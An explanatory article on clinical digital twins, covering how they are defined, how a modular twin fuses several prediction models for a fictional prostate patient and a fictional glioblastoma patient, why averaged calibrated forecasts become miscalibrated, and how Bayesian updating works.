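# Digital twins in medicine: predictive, evolving and informed twins, and the validation and oversight each needs

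## What a clinical digital twin is, and what makes one predictive, evolving or informed

A clinical digital twin is a computer model of one patient that takes in the patient's data as they accumulate and makes predictions that help doctors decide on care. The idea comes from engineering. In a 2002 presentation at the University of Michigan, Michael Grieves proposed that a physical product should have a virtual counterpart, with information flowing both ways, and around 2010 NASA engineers named this a digital twin. Aerospace companies went on to use such models to predict when an engine would need maintenance. Medical researchers adopted the term later and have used it rather loosely, for simulations of the heart, monitoring dashboards, risk scores and populations of made-up patients.

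A urologist is assessing a man for a prostate biopsy. The urologist knows his age, family history, rectal examination result and level of PSA, a blood protein that can rise with prostate cancer. The man then has an MRI scan, and a radiologist uses a scale called PI-RADS to score how suspicious it looks. A biopsy would tell them more, because a pathologist could grade the tissue itself, but it is invasive and can cause complications, so doctors want to avoid unnecessary ones.

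Nitschke, Brandl and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Design for a Digital Twin in Clinical Patient Care*, using a fictional patient named John Smith. His twin would hold all of those measurements and every value it had predicted for him so far. Before the MRI scan, only one of its three models can run, a risk calculator that uses the clinical findings alone. Once the MRI results arrive, the other two can run, and the twin combines the three results into a single probability that a biopsy would find high-grade cancer. The urologist uses that probability to decide whether to order the biopsy or keep monitoring the PSA. If the biopsy goes ahead, its result comes back within days and replaces the prediction. The completed record then goes into the digital cohort, the stored data of earlier and current patients, and the models train again on the enlarged cohort perhaps once a year,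 or less often.

### Models, shadows and twins

Most reviewers now start from the definition in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies. It describes a digital twin as something that mimics a particular system, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions of some value. The committee also made two-way interaction central, meaning that data from the real object change the model and the model's output changes what happens to the object.

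The return path can run through a person, which matters a great deal in medicine. The loop can also be slow. In one of the committee's examples, a cancer patient's twin changes after each round of imaging, and the treatment plan changes after that. Sadée, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical digital twins*, likewise suggest updating a cancer patient's twin after each cycle of chemotherapy. In an operating theatre, though, the loop might have to finish in under a second.

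Howe (2026), in *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"*, distinguishes digital models, digital shadows and digital twins by the direction in which data flow automatically. A digital model has no automatic flow, so somebody has to update it by hand. A digital shadow receives the patient's data automatically but sends nothing back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions. In a urology clinic, an online calculator into which a nurse types a PSA value is a digital model. A screen that pulls in each new PSA result and redraws the man's risk curve, but plays no part in his care, is a digital shadow. It becomes a twin when the risk estimate informs the biopsy decision and the result of that decision informs the next estimate.

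That last step is not sharply defined, because the same software can fall on either side of the line depending on whether a doctor acts on it. If the return path also had to be automatic, almost nothing in medicine would qualify, because a doctor or patient nearly always stands in between. The National Academies' definition allows a human to be part of the return path, and clinical usage more or less has to do the same. Drug developers use "twin" in another sense, for a one-off forecast from a trial participant's baseline data, although Yang (2026), who surveys those uses in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, holds that a predictive model with no decision loop is not a twin.

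Most published medical twins do not meet the National Academies' definition. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications and usage patterns* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) included 149 papers from January 2017 to July 2024 that claimed to have built or evaluated a digital twin of a person or of some part of one. Eighteen (12.08%) met the full definition. The largest group, 56 papers, described a model of an individual patient that nobody updated or used for a decision. Another 31 described a personal model used for a single decision. The rest described general models of human physiology (15), simulated groups of patients (15) and digital shadows (14).

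In 17 of the 18 twins that qualified, a person decided whether to follow the advice. One of these twins estimates how much fentanyl a patient is absorbing from a skin patch, receives the patient's breathing rate and pain score, and advises when to change the patch. The only fully automatic twin was a proposed implanted defibrillator that would learn its owner's normal heart pattern and correct dangerous rhythms.

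The 12% figure is too generous because eight of the 18 papers describe just three metabolic systems, so the number of separate twins is nearer a dozen. It is also too harsh, because it applies a 2024 definition to papers that were mostly written earlier. Some of the models that did not meet the definition still did everything their patients needed. One team modelled a patient's heart to locate the tissue causing an irregular rhythm, and once doctors have destroyed that tissue, there is no reason to keep updating the model. Definitions in the field have also never been uniform. *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use* (Drummond and Gonsard, 2024) found 55 papers that defined the term, and only eight of those definitions mentioned two-way communication.

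Tudor and colleagues also report that only two of the 149 papers mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, which the National Academies regard as essential. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose. A risk calculator with a mistyped coefficient would fail this check. Validation means checking that those equations describe the real world well enough for the intended use. A calculator that computes its formula correctly would still fail validation if the formula overstated the risk for men in the clinic using it. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the answer could be and which sources of error contribute most.

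Later reviewers repeat the figure of two out of 149, but it counts only papers in which the full term appears. About two thirds of the 149 addressed validation or uncertainty in some way, though the depth varied widely. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the state of the evidence. Among 44 publications from 2022 onwards, it found that few teams had tested a twin on patients from outside its development data, and hardly any had evaluated one prospectively, on patients followed forward in time. This is a rough reading, because the review did not formally appraise study quality and only ten of the 44 publications were original studies. The findings are consistent with Drummond and Gonsard's count, in which 78 of 80 claimed twins were still at a preclinical stage.

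### Three two-way exchanges

The division into predictive, evolving and informed twins comes from Nitschke and colleagues, who tie each word to a different two-way exchange.

A *predictive* twin exchanges information with the patient. It uses John Smith's measurements to produce a forecast, which then influences his care through the urologist. The forecast may be of a finding not yet measured, the result of a possible treatment, or the course of the disease without intervention.

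An *evolving* twin also sends its finished record to the digital cohort and receives models trained on the enlarged cohort. John Smith benefits from the records of earlier patients, and his biopsy result helps later ones. Nitschke and colleagues expect this exchange to let a twin follow slow changes in the population, such as a rising average age.

An *informed* twin exchanges knowledge with medical experts and draws on the evidence they have produced. A clinical guideline is rewritten as rules that a computer can run on a patient's data, and it becomes one of the models in the twin. Its output is combined with those of the other models, using an adjustable weight. Developers can also restrict the twin to answers the guideline allows. Experts can learn from the twin in turn by examining cases where its prediction disagreed with the guideline, once the true outcome is known.

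Only the first exchange is part of the National Academies' definition, so a system without it isn't a twin, but a twin can work well with fixed models and no guideline inside. The third exchange is the least well defined. Putting a guideline into a twin is a clear engineering task, but using the twin to improve the guideline depends on experts who collect the disagreements, work out which side was right and revise the guideline. Nitschke and colleagues say little about how that would happen, beyond hoping that the comparisons could bring new insights into the disease.

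A twin is evolving in the Heidelberg sense only when its models retrain, which can change a patient's probability even if no new data about him has come in. This is easy to confuse with the updating that every twin does, which the National Academies' phrase about dynamic updating covers. When John Smith's MRI score arrives, for example, his probability changes but the models stay the same.

Nitschke and colleagues also describe their twin as modular, meaning that developers can add or replace one model without rebuilding the rest, which is how they incorporate a guideline. It is also interpretable and explainable, meaning that a doctor can trace which data and models shaped a value and switch off a branch that looks implausible. Their design is meant to have all of these features at once.

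It is a design, though, not yet a tested product. The article is a perspective piece, and the group generated and analysed no datasets for it. Its second example patient, a woman with an aggressive brain tumour called glioblastoma, is fictional, like John Smith. In separate work, the group has built and analysed a first component, which combines guidelines with machine-learning models to classify brain tumours. They advise others to start with a single decision tool too, and to extend it later.

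### Five clinical claims

A hospital can't tell how much proof to ask for just from knowing that a twin is predictive, evolving or informed. Vallée (2026), an epidemiologist at Foch Hospital in Suresnes, France, starts from that problem in *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins*. The paper sorts systems into five categories by the clinical claim made for them, whatever technology they run on. The same prostate twin could fall under any of the five, depending on the claim.

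| Claim | What the prostate twin would be doing | Main evidence Vallée asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Showing his PSA results and scans over time | Accurate data, reliable measurement, a display that users understand |
| Predictive | Giving the probability that a biopsy would find high-grade cancer | Tests on patients from other places and periods, calibration, results for subgroups |
| Counterfactual | Estimating how he would fare with surgery and with surveillance | An explicit causal question, and control for the reasons why patients received different treatments |
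| Interventional | Advising the urologist to skip the biopsy | Prospective tests of safety, benefit and fit with clinical work; monitoring after release |
| Population-health | Helping a region decide which men to screen first | Calibration in the target population, checks on fairness, monitoring for loss of accuracy |

Vallée argues that if somebody sells or deploys a dashboard as a digital twin, the proof should match the claim. This is not a definition, and a dashboard does not become a twin by making a descriptive claim. A three-dimensional model of a heart may be good enough for explaining an operation to a patient, but it needs stronger proof if a surgeon starts using it to choose treatments, even though the model has not changed.

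The scheme is one author's proposal, and it lists kinds of evidence but sets no standard for how good the results must be. Predictive and interventional claims will also be hard to keep separate in practice. For a busy urologist, a screen showing "2% risk" is effectively a recommendation.

Vallée thinks the most common error between the laboratory and the clinic is to take good discrimination as proof that a model is valid for clinical use. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen man with high-grade cancer than to a randomly chosen man without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what actually happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 men with a predicted risk of 20%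 will turn out to have the disease.

A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every man the right risk, always below 50%, and then a fault doubles all the numbers. The order of the men stays the same, so the AUC does too. But a man whose true risk is 8% now shows up as 16%, and if his urologist does a biopsy on anyone above 10%, he has an unnecessary biopsy. Such decisions depend on the absolute risk, which is why Vallée treats calibration as a precondition for individual decisions.

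Engineers also use "calibration" to mean fitting a model's parameters to data, and the National Academies list "model calibration" in this sense among the routine tasks of a twin. A team can truthfully report that it has calibrated a tumour model to a patient's scans without having checked any of the model's predicted risks against outcomes.

### Why one scheme is not enough

The Heidelberg scheme and Vallée's define "predictive" differently. In the Heidelberg scheme, Nitschke and colleagues use it for both a forecast of John Smith's biopsy result and a comparison of the treatments he might have afterwards. Vallée separates the two because the comparison is a claim about cause and effect. A model can predict very accurately how men did after surgery partly because surgeons tended to operate on the fitter ones, and it would then mislead a frail man about what surgery would do for him. Anyone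 relying only on the Heidelberg label could accept evidence for the forecast as evidence for the comparison.

Vallée's list has the opposite gap, because it doesn't separate twins whose models change from twins whose models stay fixed. If two hospitals' twins make the same predictive claim based on the same excellent test results, they belong in the same row of the table, even if one hospital keeps its models fixed and the other retrains them every year. After the first retraining, though, the test results describe models that the retraining hospital no longer runs. The National Academies' committee warned that changes in the patient, the data collection or the models can each affect the validation, which may therefore have to be continual. Vallée does want monitoring after release, and rules for updating that the developers write beforehand. But they can't write those rules without knowing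 which parts of the twin can change. The models can change in an evolving twin, and an informed twin's output can also change when somebody edits the guideline's rules, even without new data from any patient.

So a hospital considering John Smith's twin would need to know both its type and the kind of claim it makes. With yearly retraining and a built-in biopsy guideline, the twin is predictive, evolving and informed at once. Its claim is predictive while the urologist reads a probability and decides for himself, but becomes interventional once the screen reads "no biopsy needed".

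## How a twin combines many models into one picture of a patient

John Smith's probability of high-grade cancer comes from three models, which different teams built for different purposes. The twin has to run them in a workable order, still work when one of them lacks its data, and give the urologist one number. Nitschke and colleagues handle this with a layer of software around the models. An earlier modular design by Gaebel and colleagues had no strategy for cases where several models estimate the same thing, as its developers acknowledged. The Heidelberg layer mostly addresses that gap. It deserves a close look because it can produce a bad number even when every model inside it is good.

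### From hospital records to the screen

A hospital keeps John Smith's data in several places and formats. His PSA values may be in a laboratory database, his family history in a Word or PDF file and his scans in an image archive. A program called the data transformer extracts the data, converts it to one format and passes it to the twin's data store. One part of the store holds every value measured or predicted for John Smith so far, and the other holds the digital cohort.

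The twin has a catalogue of models alongside its data store. For each attribute (a single item of information about a patient), the catalogue lists what produces it and which models use it. The PI-RADS score, for example, has two sources, the radiologist and an image-analysis program, and is an input to two models. A program called the backend builder links the entries wherever one model's output is another's input. The result is a knowledge graph, a network of facts and their connections, for this one patient. To add a model, developers only have to add its entries.

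The graph has two types of node. An *attribute* node holds a piece of information about the patient, such as a blood value, an image, a mutation or a treatment decision. Each attribute has its own *fusion model*, a rule that merges several values for it into one. A *base model* node predicts one set of attributes from another. The rest of the graph doesn't depend on how a base model works, so it can be a machine-learning model, a simulation of the body, a guideline rewritten as rules or a person. In John Smith's graph, the radiologist is formally a base model that outputs a PI-RADS score.

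When new data arrive, the twin starts its run function. Each base model runs once all its inputs are available and passes its output to the fusion model at the next attribute, which merges it with any others. The merged value may be the last missing input of a model further along. This continues until no value changes. The models run independently, so a slow simulation doesn't delay a quick calculator.

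The doctor then sees the results on a dashboard. Each value is shown with its error, its history, whether it was measured or predicted, and the models and measurements that raised or lowered it. The doctor can also change an input, such as adding ten years to the patient's age, to see what would happen.

### Replacing predictions and averaging them

A fusion model works in one of two ways. In *overwrite mode*, a value from outside the graph replaces every prediction. For example, the image-analysis program might give John Smith's MRI a PI-RADS score of 4 before a radiologist has looked at it. Once the radiologist enters a 3, the twin uses that instead. Overwriting makes sense for a biopsy result. It is more debatable for a PI-RADS score, because another radiologist might score the same MRI differently, but the design treats both as the true value.

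In *aggregation mode*, there is no outside value yet, and the fusion model combines the predictions. For the probability of high-grade cancer, it uses a weighted average in which each model's weight reflects its past performance on similar patients. The risks and weights in this table are invented.

| Base model | What it uses | Risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculator | Age, PSA, rectal examination, family history, earlier biopsy | 0.30 | 0.2 |
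| Mixed model | Clinical data and the PI-RADS score | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Radiomics model | Numerical features that software measures in the MRI images | 0.60 | 0.3 |

Before the MRI only the clinical calculator has all its inputs, so the fusion model passes on its answer, 0.30. After the MRI all three models run:

$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.515$$

If another hospital did the scan and sent only the written report, the twin has the PI-RADS score but no images, so the radiomics model can't run. The fusion model drops it and rescales the other two weights to 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7 so that they add up to 1. The fused risk becomes (0.06 + 0.275)/0.7, or 0.479. If the images had arrived but nobody had recorded the rectal examination, the clinical calculator would have dropped out instead, and the fused risk would have been 0.569.

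This tolerance of missing data is useful because hospital records are full of gaps. But the result for John Smith varies by nine percentage points depending on which file is missing, even though his prostate is the same in all three cases. The rescaling also assumes that the remaining weights are still in the right proportion to each other. This may not be true, because a model that should get a small weight alongside a better one can need a much larger weight when the better one is absent.

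### Keeping a value from feeding back on itself

Each model adds its signature to a list attached to the value it produces. By the time a value reaches the urologist, this list, called the provenance chain, includes every attribute and model that influenced it. The urologist can use the chain to trace a surprising probability back to its sources, and the twin uses it to stop loops.

Suppose the hospital adds a model that estimates a PI-RADS score from the probability of cancer, for men who haven't had a scan. The graph now contains a loop, because the mixed model computes the probability from the score. If each trip round the loop raised the probability by a tenth, John Smith's 0.30 would pass 0.58 after seven trips, with no new information about him. The Heidelberg rule prevents this. Before accepting an update, a fusion model checks the update's chain of signatures and discards the update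 if it finds its own. The probability can therefore influence the estimated score without feeding back into itself. A measured value starts a new chain containing only its own signature.

Taken literally, the rule can also block good information. Suppose the clinical calculator finishes first. Its probability of 0.30 goes to the new model, which estimates a PI-RADS score, and that score carries the probability's signature. The image-analysis program then finishes and improves the score. The mixed model uses the better score to compute a new probability, but the chain still carries the old signature, so the fusion model discards the result and the probability stays at 0.30. If the image-analysis program had finished first, its score would have counted, so the same patient with the same data could get two different answers depending on the order. This doesn't happen once a radiologist enters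 a score, and running the programs in a fixed order would make the answer repeatable, but a tester would have to know to look for the problem.

### Six survival models on different clocks

The fictional glioblastoma patient, Sarah Jane, has had surgery to remove her tumour, and her doctors are considering chemotherapy or radiotherapy. The doctor enters a treatment, and the twin estimates how long Sarah Jane would live. Nitschke and colleagues chose six published models for this, whose outputs are in different units.

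| What the model uses | What it gives | Role in a six-month question |
|---|---|---|
| MRI features, clinical data | Survival in days | Contributes |
| MRI features, clinical and molecular data | Under 6, 6 to 18, or over 18 months | Contributes |
| MRI images and features, clinical data | Survival in days, plus tumour markers | Contributes |
| Age, physical condition, extent of surgery, treatment | Survival at 6 or 12 months | Contributes |
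| Age, extent of surgery, treatment | Survival at 1, 2 or 3 years | Checks |
| Age, physical condition, a tumour marker, chemotherapy | Survival at 1, 2 or 3 years | Checks |

The doctor first sets the timescale, for example the chance of being alive in six months. Models that answer at that level of detail or finer contribute to the estimate, and coarser ones only check it. To convert a forecast in days, the fusion model adds up the probability of death on each day from 0 to 180 and subtracts the total from 1. In symbols, if $f(t)$ is the probability density of dying at time $t$, the chance of being alive at 180 days is

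$$S(180) = 1 - \int_0^{180} f(t)\,dt$$

This works only if the model gives a full distribution. If it gives just one number, such as 410 days, there is nothing to add up until somebody supplies the spread around that number.

Everyone who is alive after a year was also alive after six months, so the one-year survival probability can never be higher than the six-month one. If the fused six-month estimate is 0.62 and a yearly model gives 0.70 for one year, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone. Nitschke and colleagues want the twin to then pass all the information back to the doctor and highlight the conflict.

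The check is weak, though. A one-year figure of 0.61 would pass, but it would mean that almost nobody dies between the sixth and twelfth months of a disease with a median survival of about 15 months. The design also leaves the checking models off the provenance chain, so a doctor couldn't later tell from it which models had checked the estimate. A more thorough solution would be to use only models that return a whole survival curve and to average the curves with the same weights at every time point. Survival curves never rise, so their average wouldn't either, and the fused forecast couldn't give a patient a better chance of being alive at a later date than at an earlier one. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes this kind of pooling for weather forecasts. However, most of the six glioblastoma models don't return a whole curve.

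Averaging also shrinks the effect of a treatment when most of the models don't account for it, which is a more serious problem for the doctor's question. Of the four models that contribute at six months, only one takes the treatment into account. Suppose that model gives 0.70 with radiotherapy and 0.50 without, and each of the other three gives the same answer either way. With equal weights, the fused difference is a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points, and the doctor could easily conclude that the choice hardly matters.

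### When a prediction becomes an input

One of the six models also predicts from the MRI scan whether the tumour's MGMT gene has a chemical mark, called methylation, on its control region. The gene codes for a protein that repairs DNA. Temozolomide, the usual chemotherapy drug for glioblastoma, works by damaging the tumour's DNA, and the protein undoes the damage. A methylated tumour makes less of the protein, so the drug works better. *mpMRI‐based MGMT methylation status prediction for glioblastoma through off‐the‐shelf deep features* gives a median survival of 22 months for patients with a methylated tumour and 12 months for the others.

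A laboratory normally tests for methylation in tumour tissue. If Sarah Jane has a test result, overwrite mode puts it into the graph in place of the prediction. If she has none, the twin uses the predicted status as an input to another of the survival models. Test results are often missing. Of the 404 patients used to train the imaging part of that survival model, 281 had no clear MGMT result (Fathi Kazerooni, Saxena and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical measures, radiomics, and genomics offer synergistic value in AI-based prediction*).

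Oulia, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, trained 1,380 configurations of an image-recognition network to predict from MRI scans whether a tumour's MGMT promoter is methylated. Of the 582 patients, they kept a fifth as a test set and used the rest to train and compare configurations. The best configuration reached an AUC of 0.64 in the comparison and 0.55 on the test set, barely better than guessing. The paper gives this configuration's test accuracy as 56% in one place and 53% in another. Calling every tumour methylated would have scored about 53%. Combining several types of MRI scan, in three different ways, did no better than the best single type.

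Other groups report better results. *Noninvasive MGMT-promotor methylation prediction in high grade gliomas using conventional MRI* (Zahirovic, Salomonsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.69 in 70 patients, based on the ratio of tumour volume to the swelling around it. *Radiomics and AI-Based Prediction of MGMT Methylation Status in Glioblastoma* reports 81.6% accuracy, but from repeated splits of one dataset, with no test on independent patients. The fall from 0.64 to 0.55 that Oulia and colleagues found on unseen patients is a good reason to be careful with figures like that. The model in the Heidelberg example is a different one and would need its own test, but it would be optimistic to assume that a marker predicted from MRI is right much more often than a coin toss.

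The downstream survival model can't account for uncertainty in a predicted marker. Fathi Kazerooni and colleagues built it using laboratory results from 112 patients, so it treats the marker as known. Suppose the MRI model gives a 0.55 probability of methylation, and the survival model gives an 18-month survival probability of 0.50 for a methylated tumour and 0.30 for an unmethylated one (all three numbers are invented). If the twin rounds the prediction to "methylated", the doctor sees 0.50. It would be better to run the survival model for both cases and weight the results by the probability of each, which gives 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.41. In the Heidelberg scheme, each value moves through the graph with a provenance chain that lists its sources but not how reliable they were. Developers who want the weighted estimate would have to add that calculation.

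The imaging part of this survival model averages the outputs of two classifiers into an index. One classifier was trained to identify patients who died within six months, and the other to identify those who lived beyond 18 months. A higher index means longer expected survival, but it is not a probability of being alive at six months, so a fusion model that averaged it with probabilities would be combining different quantities.

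### Why an average of good forecasts is not a good forecast

Averaging goes wrong even when every model is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, as long as each has some weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

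In an invented example, half of 1,000 men have high-grade cancer. A blood model and an MRI model each sort the men into high and low risk, and each is right for 80% of the men with cancer and 80% of those without. The two models make their mistakes independently. Each gives the men it puts at high risk a risk of 0.80 and the rest a risk of 0.20. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because 400 of the 500 men each puts at high risk have cancer, as do 100 of the 500 it puts at low risk.

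| Blood model | MRI model | Men | Men with cancer | True frequency | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 340 | 320 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One gives 0.80 | The other gives 0.20 | 320 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 340 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

When both models point to cancer, the man has two separate pieces of evidence for it, and his risk is higher than either model alone would suggest. The average of their estimates can't be that high, because an average always lies between the numbers being averaged. The 340 men at the bottom have a true risk of 6%, but the average puts it at 20%, so a urologist who biopsies anyone above 10% would biopsy all of them.

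The general proof is short. Let $Y$ be 1 if a man has cancer and 0 if he doesn't. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two forecasts, and let $p = wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$ be their average, with $w$ between 0 and 1. For any calibrated forecast $q$, the expected value of $Yq$ equals that of $q^2$, because among men who get the forecast $q$ a fraction $q$ have cancer. Applying this to both forecasts gives

$$E[Yp] = wE[p_1^2] + (1-w)E[p_2^2]$$

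If the average were calibrated too, this would have to equal $E[p^2]$. But multiplying out the square gives

$$E[p^2] = wE[p_1^2] + (1-w)E[p_2^2] - w(1-w)E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

The last term is zero only if the two forecasts always agree. Otherwise the average is miscalibrated, and the shortfall grows with the square of the disagreement.

In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the analysis from single probabilities to whole distributions, such as the forecast of Sarah Jane's survival. Averaging forecasts tends to make the combined distribution more spread out. They note that the ideal is to pool the information behind the forecasts and make one forecast from all of it.

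A modular twin splits a patient's data between several models. Nitschke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because it loses what the data would have shown in combination but lets each model learn from more patients. Fathi Kazerooni and colleagues, for example, had 516 suitable glioblastoma patients with scans and known survival, but only 112 of them had every type of data. A single model that needed every type could have learned from only those 112.

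Averaging can still be useful. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, a paper about how inefficient averages are, quotes a 1989 review that found the evidence "virtually unanimous" that combining forecasts improves accuracy. The theorem also assumes calibrated models, and real ones seldom are. Models fitted to small datasets are often overconfident, giving risks too close to 0 or 1, and averaging pulls those risks back towards the middle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites work showing that the average can then be better calibrated than the single models. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* adds that the average becomes less confident as the forecasts differ more, though it can stay overconfident when the individual forecasts are. The combined risk may therefore be too cautious, too confident or about right, and the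 only way to find out is to compare it with real outcomes.

The solution is to recalibrate the average. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed passing it through the cumulative beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. In the example with 1,000 men, setting both to 3 turns 0.80 into 0.94 and 0.20 into 0.06 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. These values are very close to the correct probabilities. But estimating the parameters requires data from patients whose outcomes are already known, and the estimates apply only to that combination of models.

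### Models that share their evidence

Combining the two estimates of 0.80 into 0.94 was right only because the models made independent mistakes. If both had used the same blood test in the same way, the second estimate would have added no evidence, and the true risk would have been 0.80, the plain average. If their evidence had partly overlapped, the true risk would usually have been between 0.80 and 0.94. The two estimates alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

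John Smith's models share much of their input data. The clinical calculator and the mixed model both use his clinical data. In the Heidelberg graph, the PI-RADS score goes into both the mixed model and the radiomics model, which together have 80% of the weight. If the radiologist scores the lesion too high, both models' estimates rise, and the urologist sees what looks like confirmation from two models. Sarah Jane's MRI can enter her forecast three times: through the imaging model's survival estimate, through the marker that the imaging model predicts, and through the image features in the model that uses that marker.

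Adding models can make this worse. Suppose the hospital installs a second mixed model that uses the same inputs as the existing one, gives the same answer and has the same weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the clinical calculator's share of the result falls from 20% to 13%, although the second model adds no new information about any patient. A developer could detect this from the provenance chain, which lists every shared source, but the published rules use the chain only to stop loops and trace values.

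### Conflicts for the doctor

Some disagreements between models can't sensibly be averaged. If one rule recommends a biopsy and another advises against it, the fusion model has to pass the conflict to the doctor or at least stop the result from going further. Nitschke and colleagues expect such deadlocks to become less likely as more models take part. That is reasonable for tied votes, but a weighted average of probabilities always returns a number, which can hide a disagreement. With equal weights, 0.10 and 0.90 average to 0.50, the same result as when both models are unsure and give 0.50. When two models disagree that much, one of them is badly wrong about this patient, and the urologist would want to find out which before acting.

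Somebody therefore has to decide how far apart the answers may be before the urologist sees three numbers instead of one. The limit should be loose enough that doctors aren't interrupted constantly, but tight enough that they see the cases that most need their attention. Nitschke and colleagues work out such a rule for survival times but not for the prostate probabilities.

Withholding a value also affects other predictions. If the twin withholds Sarah Jane's MGMT status because two predictions of it conflict, the survival model that needs the marker can't run. The fusion model then rescales the other weights, so her survival estimate changes even though the conflict was only about her MGMT status. Doctors can also change how the models are combined, by switching off a branch or by weighting each source according to how much they trust it, so two urologists could see different probabilities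 for the same man.

### Testing the whole assembly

John Smith's three models could each pass every test on their own, and the twin's probability could still be wrong, because it also depends on how the models' errors correlate. Measuring this requires running the models on the same patients. Separate tests also use the inputs each model's developers intended. Fathi Kazerooni and colleagues' results show how the model performs with a laboratory marker, but very little about how it performs with one guessed from a scan.

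The number of possible combinations adds to the work. Three models can run in seven combinations, and six models in 63. Many of these will never occur, because the same missing test rules out several models at once, but each one that does occur is in effect a different predictor with its own calibration. A hospital could count how often each combination would have come up in its past records, then compare the fused risks with the biopsy results separately for each common one. Even a thousand patients would provide little data on the rarer combinations. This is a practical reason to follow Nitschke and colleagues' advice to start with a small tool, since two models can run in only three combinations.

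## Forecasting a patient's course, and checking the forecast

Two of the forecasts John Smith's urologist might want don't depend on treatment. One is a finding nobody has measured yet, such as the cancer grade a biopsy would show. The other is the course of his disease if the urologist monitors it without treating it, for example whether his PSA will double within two years. Nitschke and colleagues place the first in an observational phase and the second in a monitoring phase, and put the effects of treatment in a separate active phase.

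A biopsy can check a prediction made in the observational phase within days, because the condition it predicts is already present or absent in the man's body. Checking a forecast made in the monitoring phase may take years, and meanwhile the man may die of something else, move away or start treatment. Because doctors rarely leave a worsening patient untreated, a model trained on hospital records predicts how the disease will progress under usual care, not how it would progress without treatment.

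Missing results also make it hard to check a twin's prediction of an unmeasured finding, such as cancer that a biopsy might detect. Men with a low predicted risk mostly skip the biopsy, so the hospital never finds out how many of them had cancer. Its biopsy results therefore come mainly from men who looked suspicious, and it learns very little about how accurate the twin was for those the urologist sent home.

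### Updating the patient's state

When a new result arrives, a twin can combine it with its earlier estimate using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{result}) \propto P(\text{result} \mid \text{state}) \times P(\text{state})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of each possible state before the result is known. The middle term is the likelihood, how often that result would occur in each state. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior.

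Suppose John Smith's risk of high-grade cancer is 0.30 before his MRI, and that a PI-RADS score of 4 or more occurs in 80% of men with high-grade cancer and 30% of men without it (invented figures). He scores 4. Multiplying the probability of such a score by the prior gives 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 for cancer and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for no cancer, so his risk rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.21), or 0.53. That becomes the prior for the next result, whose likelihood has to allow for any evidence the two results share.

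The same rule works for a quantity that changes over time. Suppose a model runs forward from the last scan and predicts a tumour volume of 20 ml, with a standard deviation of 4 ml. The new scan shows 26 ml, and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 ml. If both errors follow a bell curve, the updated volume is

$$20 + \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2}\,(26 - 20) = 23.8 \text{ ml}$$

and its standard deviation falls to 2.4 ml. The estimate moves 64% of the way towards the scan because the forecast was less certain than the measurement. With a perfect scan it would move all the way, so the overwrite mode in the Heidelberg design amounts to assuming that a measurement has no error.

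A twin can also update the patient's own parameters in this way. If a tumour is bigger than predicted, it has probably been growing faster than the model assumed, so the twin raises its estimate of the growth rate, which changes later forecasts. Vallée describes a brain tumour twin by Chaudhuri and colleagues that does this. It starts with parameter values typical of other patients and adjusts them to fit each patient's MRI scans, while its equations stay the same.

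Nitschke and colleagues use a fusion model that averages the models' estimates instead of multiplying likelihoods, so their description of the observational phase as a form of Bayesian inference is only loosely true of the published design.

### Mechanistic, data-driven and hybrid models

Bayes' rule requires a model that predicts the next measurement. A mechanistic model does this with equations for the underlying biology. *Computational modelling of biological systems now and then* (Loewe, Hunter and Kohl, 2025) describes heart models in which one set of equations gives the currents through single ion channels, another combines them into a cell's electrical signal, and others spread that signal through the tissue and out to the skin, producing a simulated ECG. Engineers use CT or MRI to shape the model to the patient's anatomy, then adjust its electrical properties until the simulated ECG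 matches the real one. A data-driven model instead learns patterns from many patients' records, and a hybrid model combines both approaches.

| Type | What it needs | How it fails outside its data |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Equations that capture the relevant biology, and enough measurements of this patient to set the parameters | The forecast still obeys the equations, but they may omit what matters, such as drug resistance |
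| Data-driven | Many records from patients like those it will serve | The forecast looks as plausible as ever but reflects the old hospital's patients, tests and habits |
| Hybrid | Both, and a decision on how tightly the equations constrain the learned part | A wrong equation can force the forecast into the wrong shape, or a flexible learned part can override a correct one |

Loewe and colleagues expect mechanistic models to generalise better, because physical laws are the same in every hospital, and data-driven models to capture more of what happens in real patients. How well a mechanistic model generalises depends on its equations, since conservation of electric charge holds everywhere but a tumour growth curve is only a convenient summary of observed growth.

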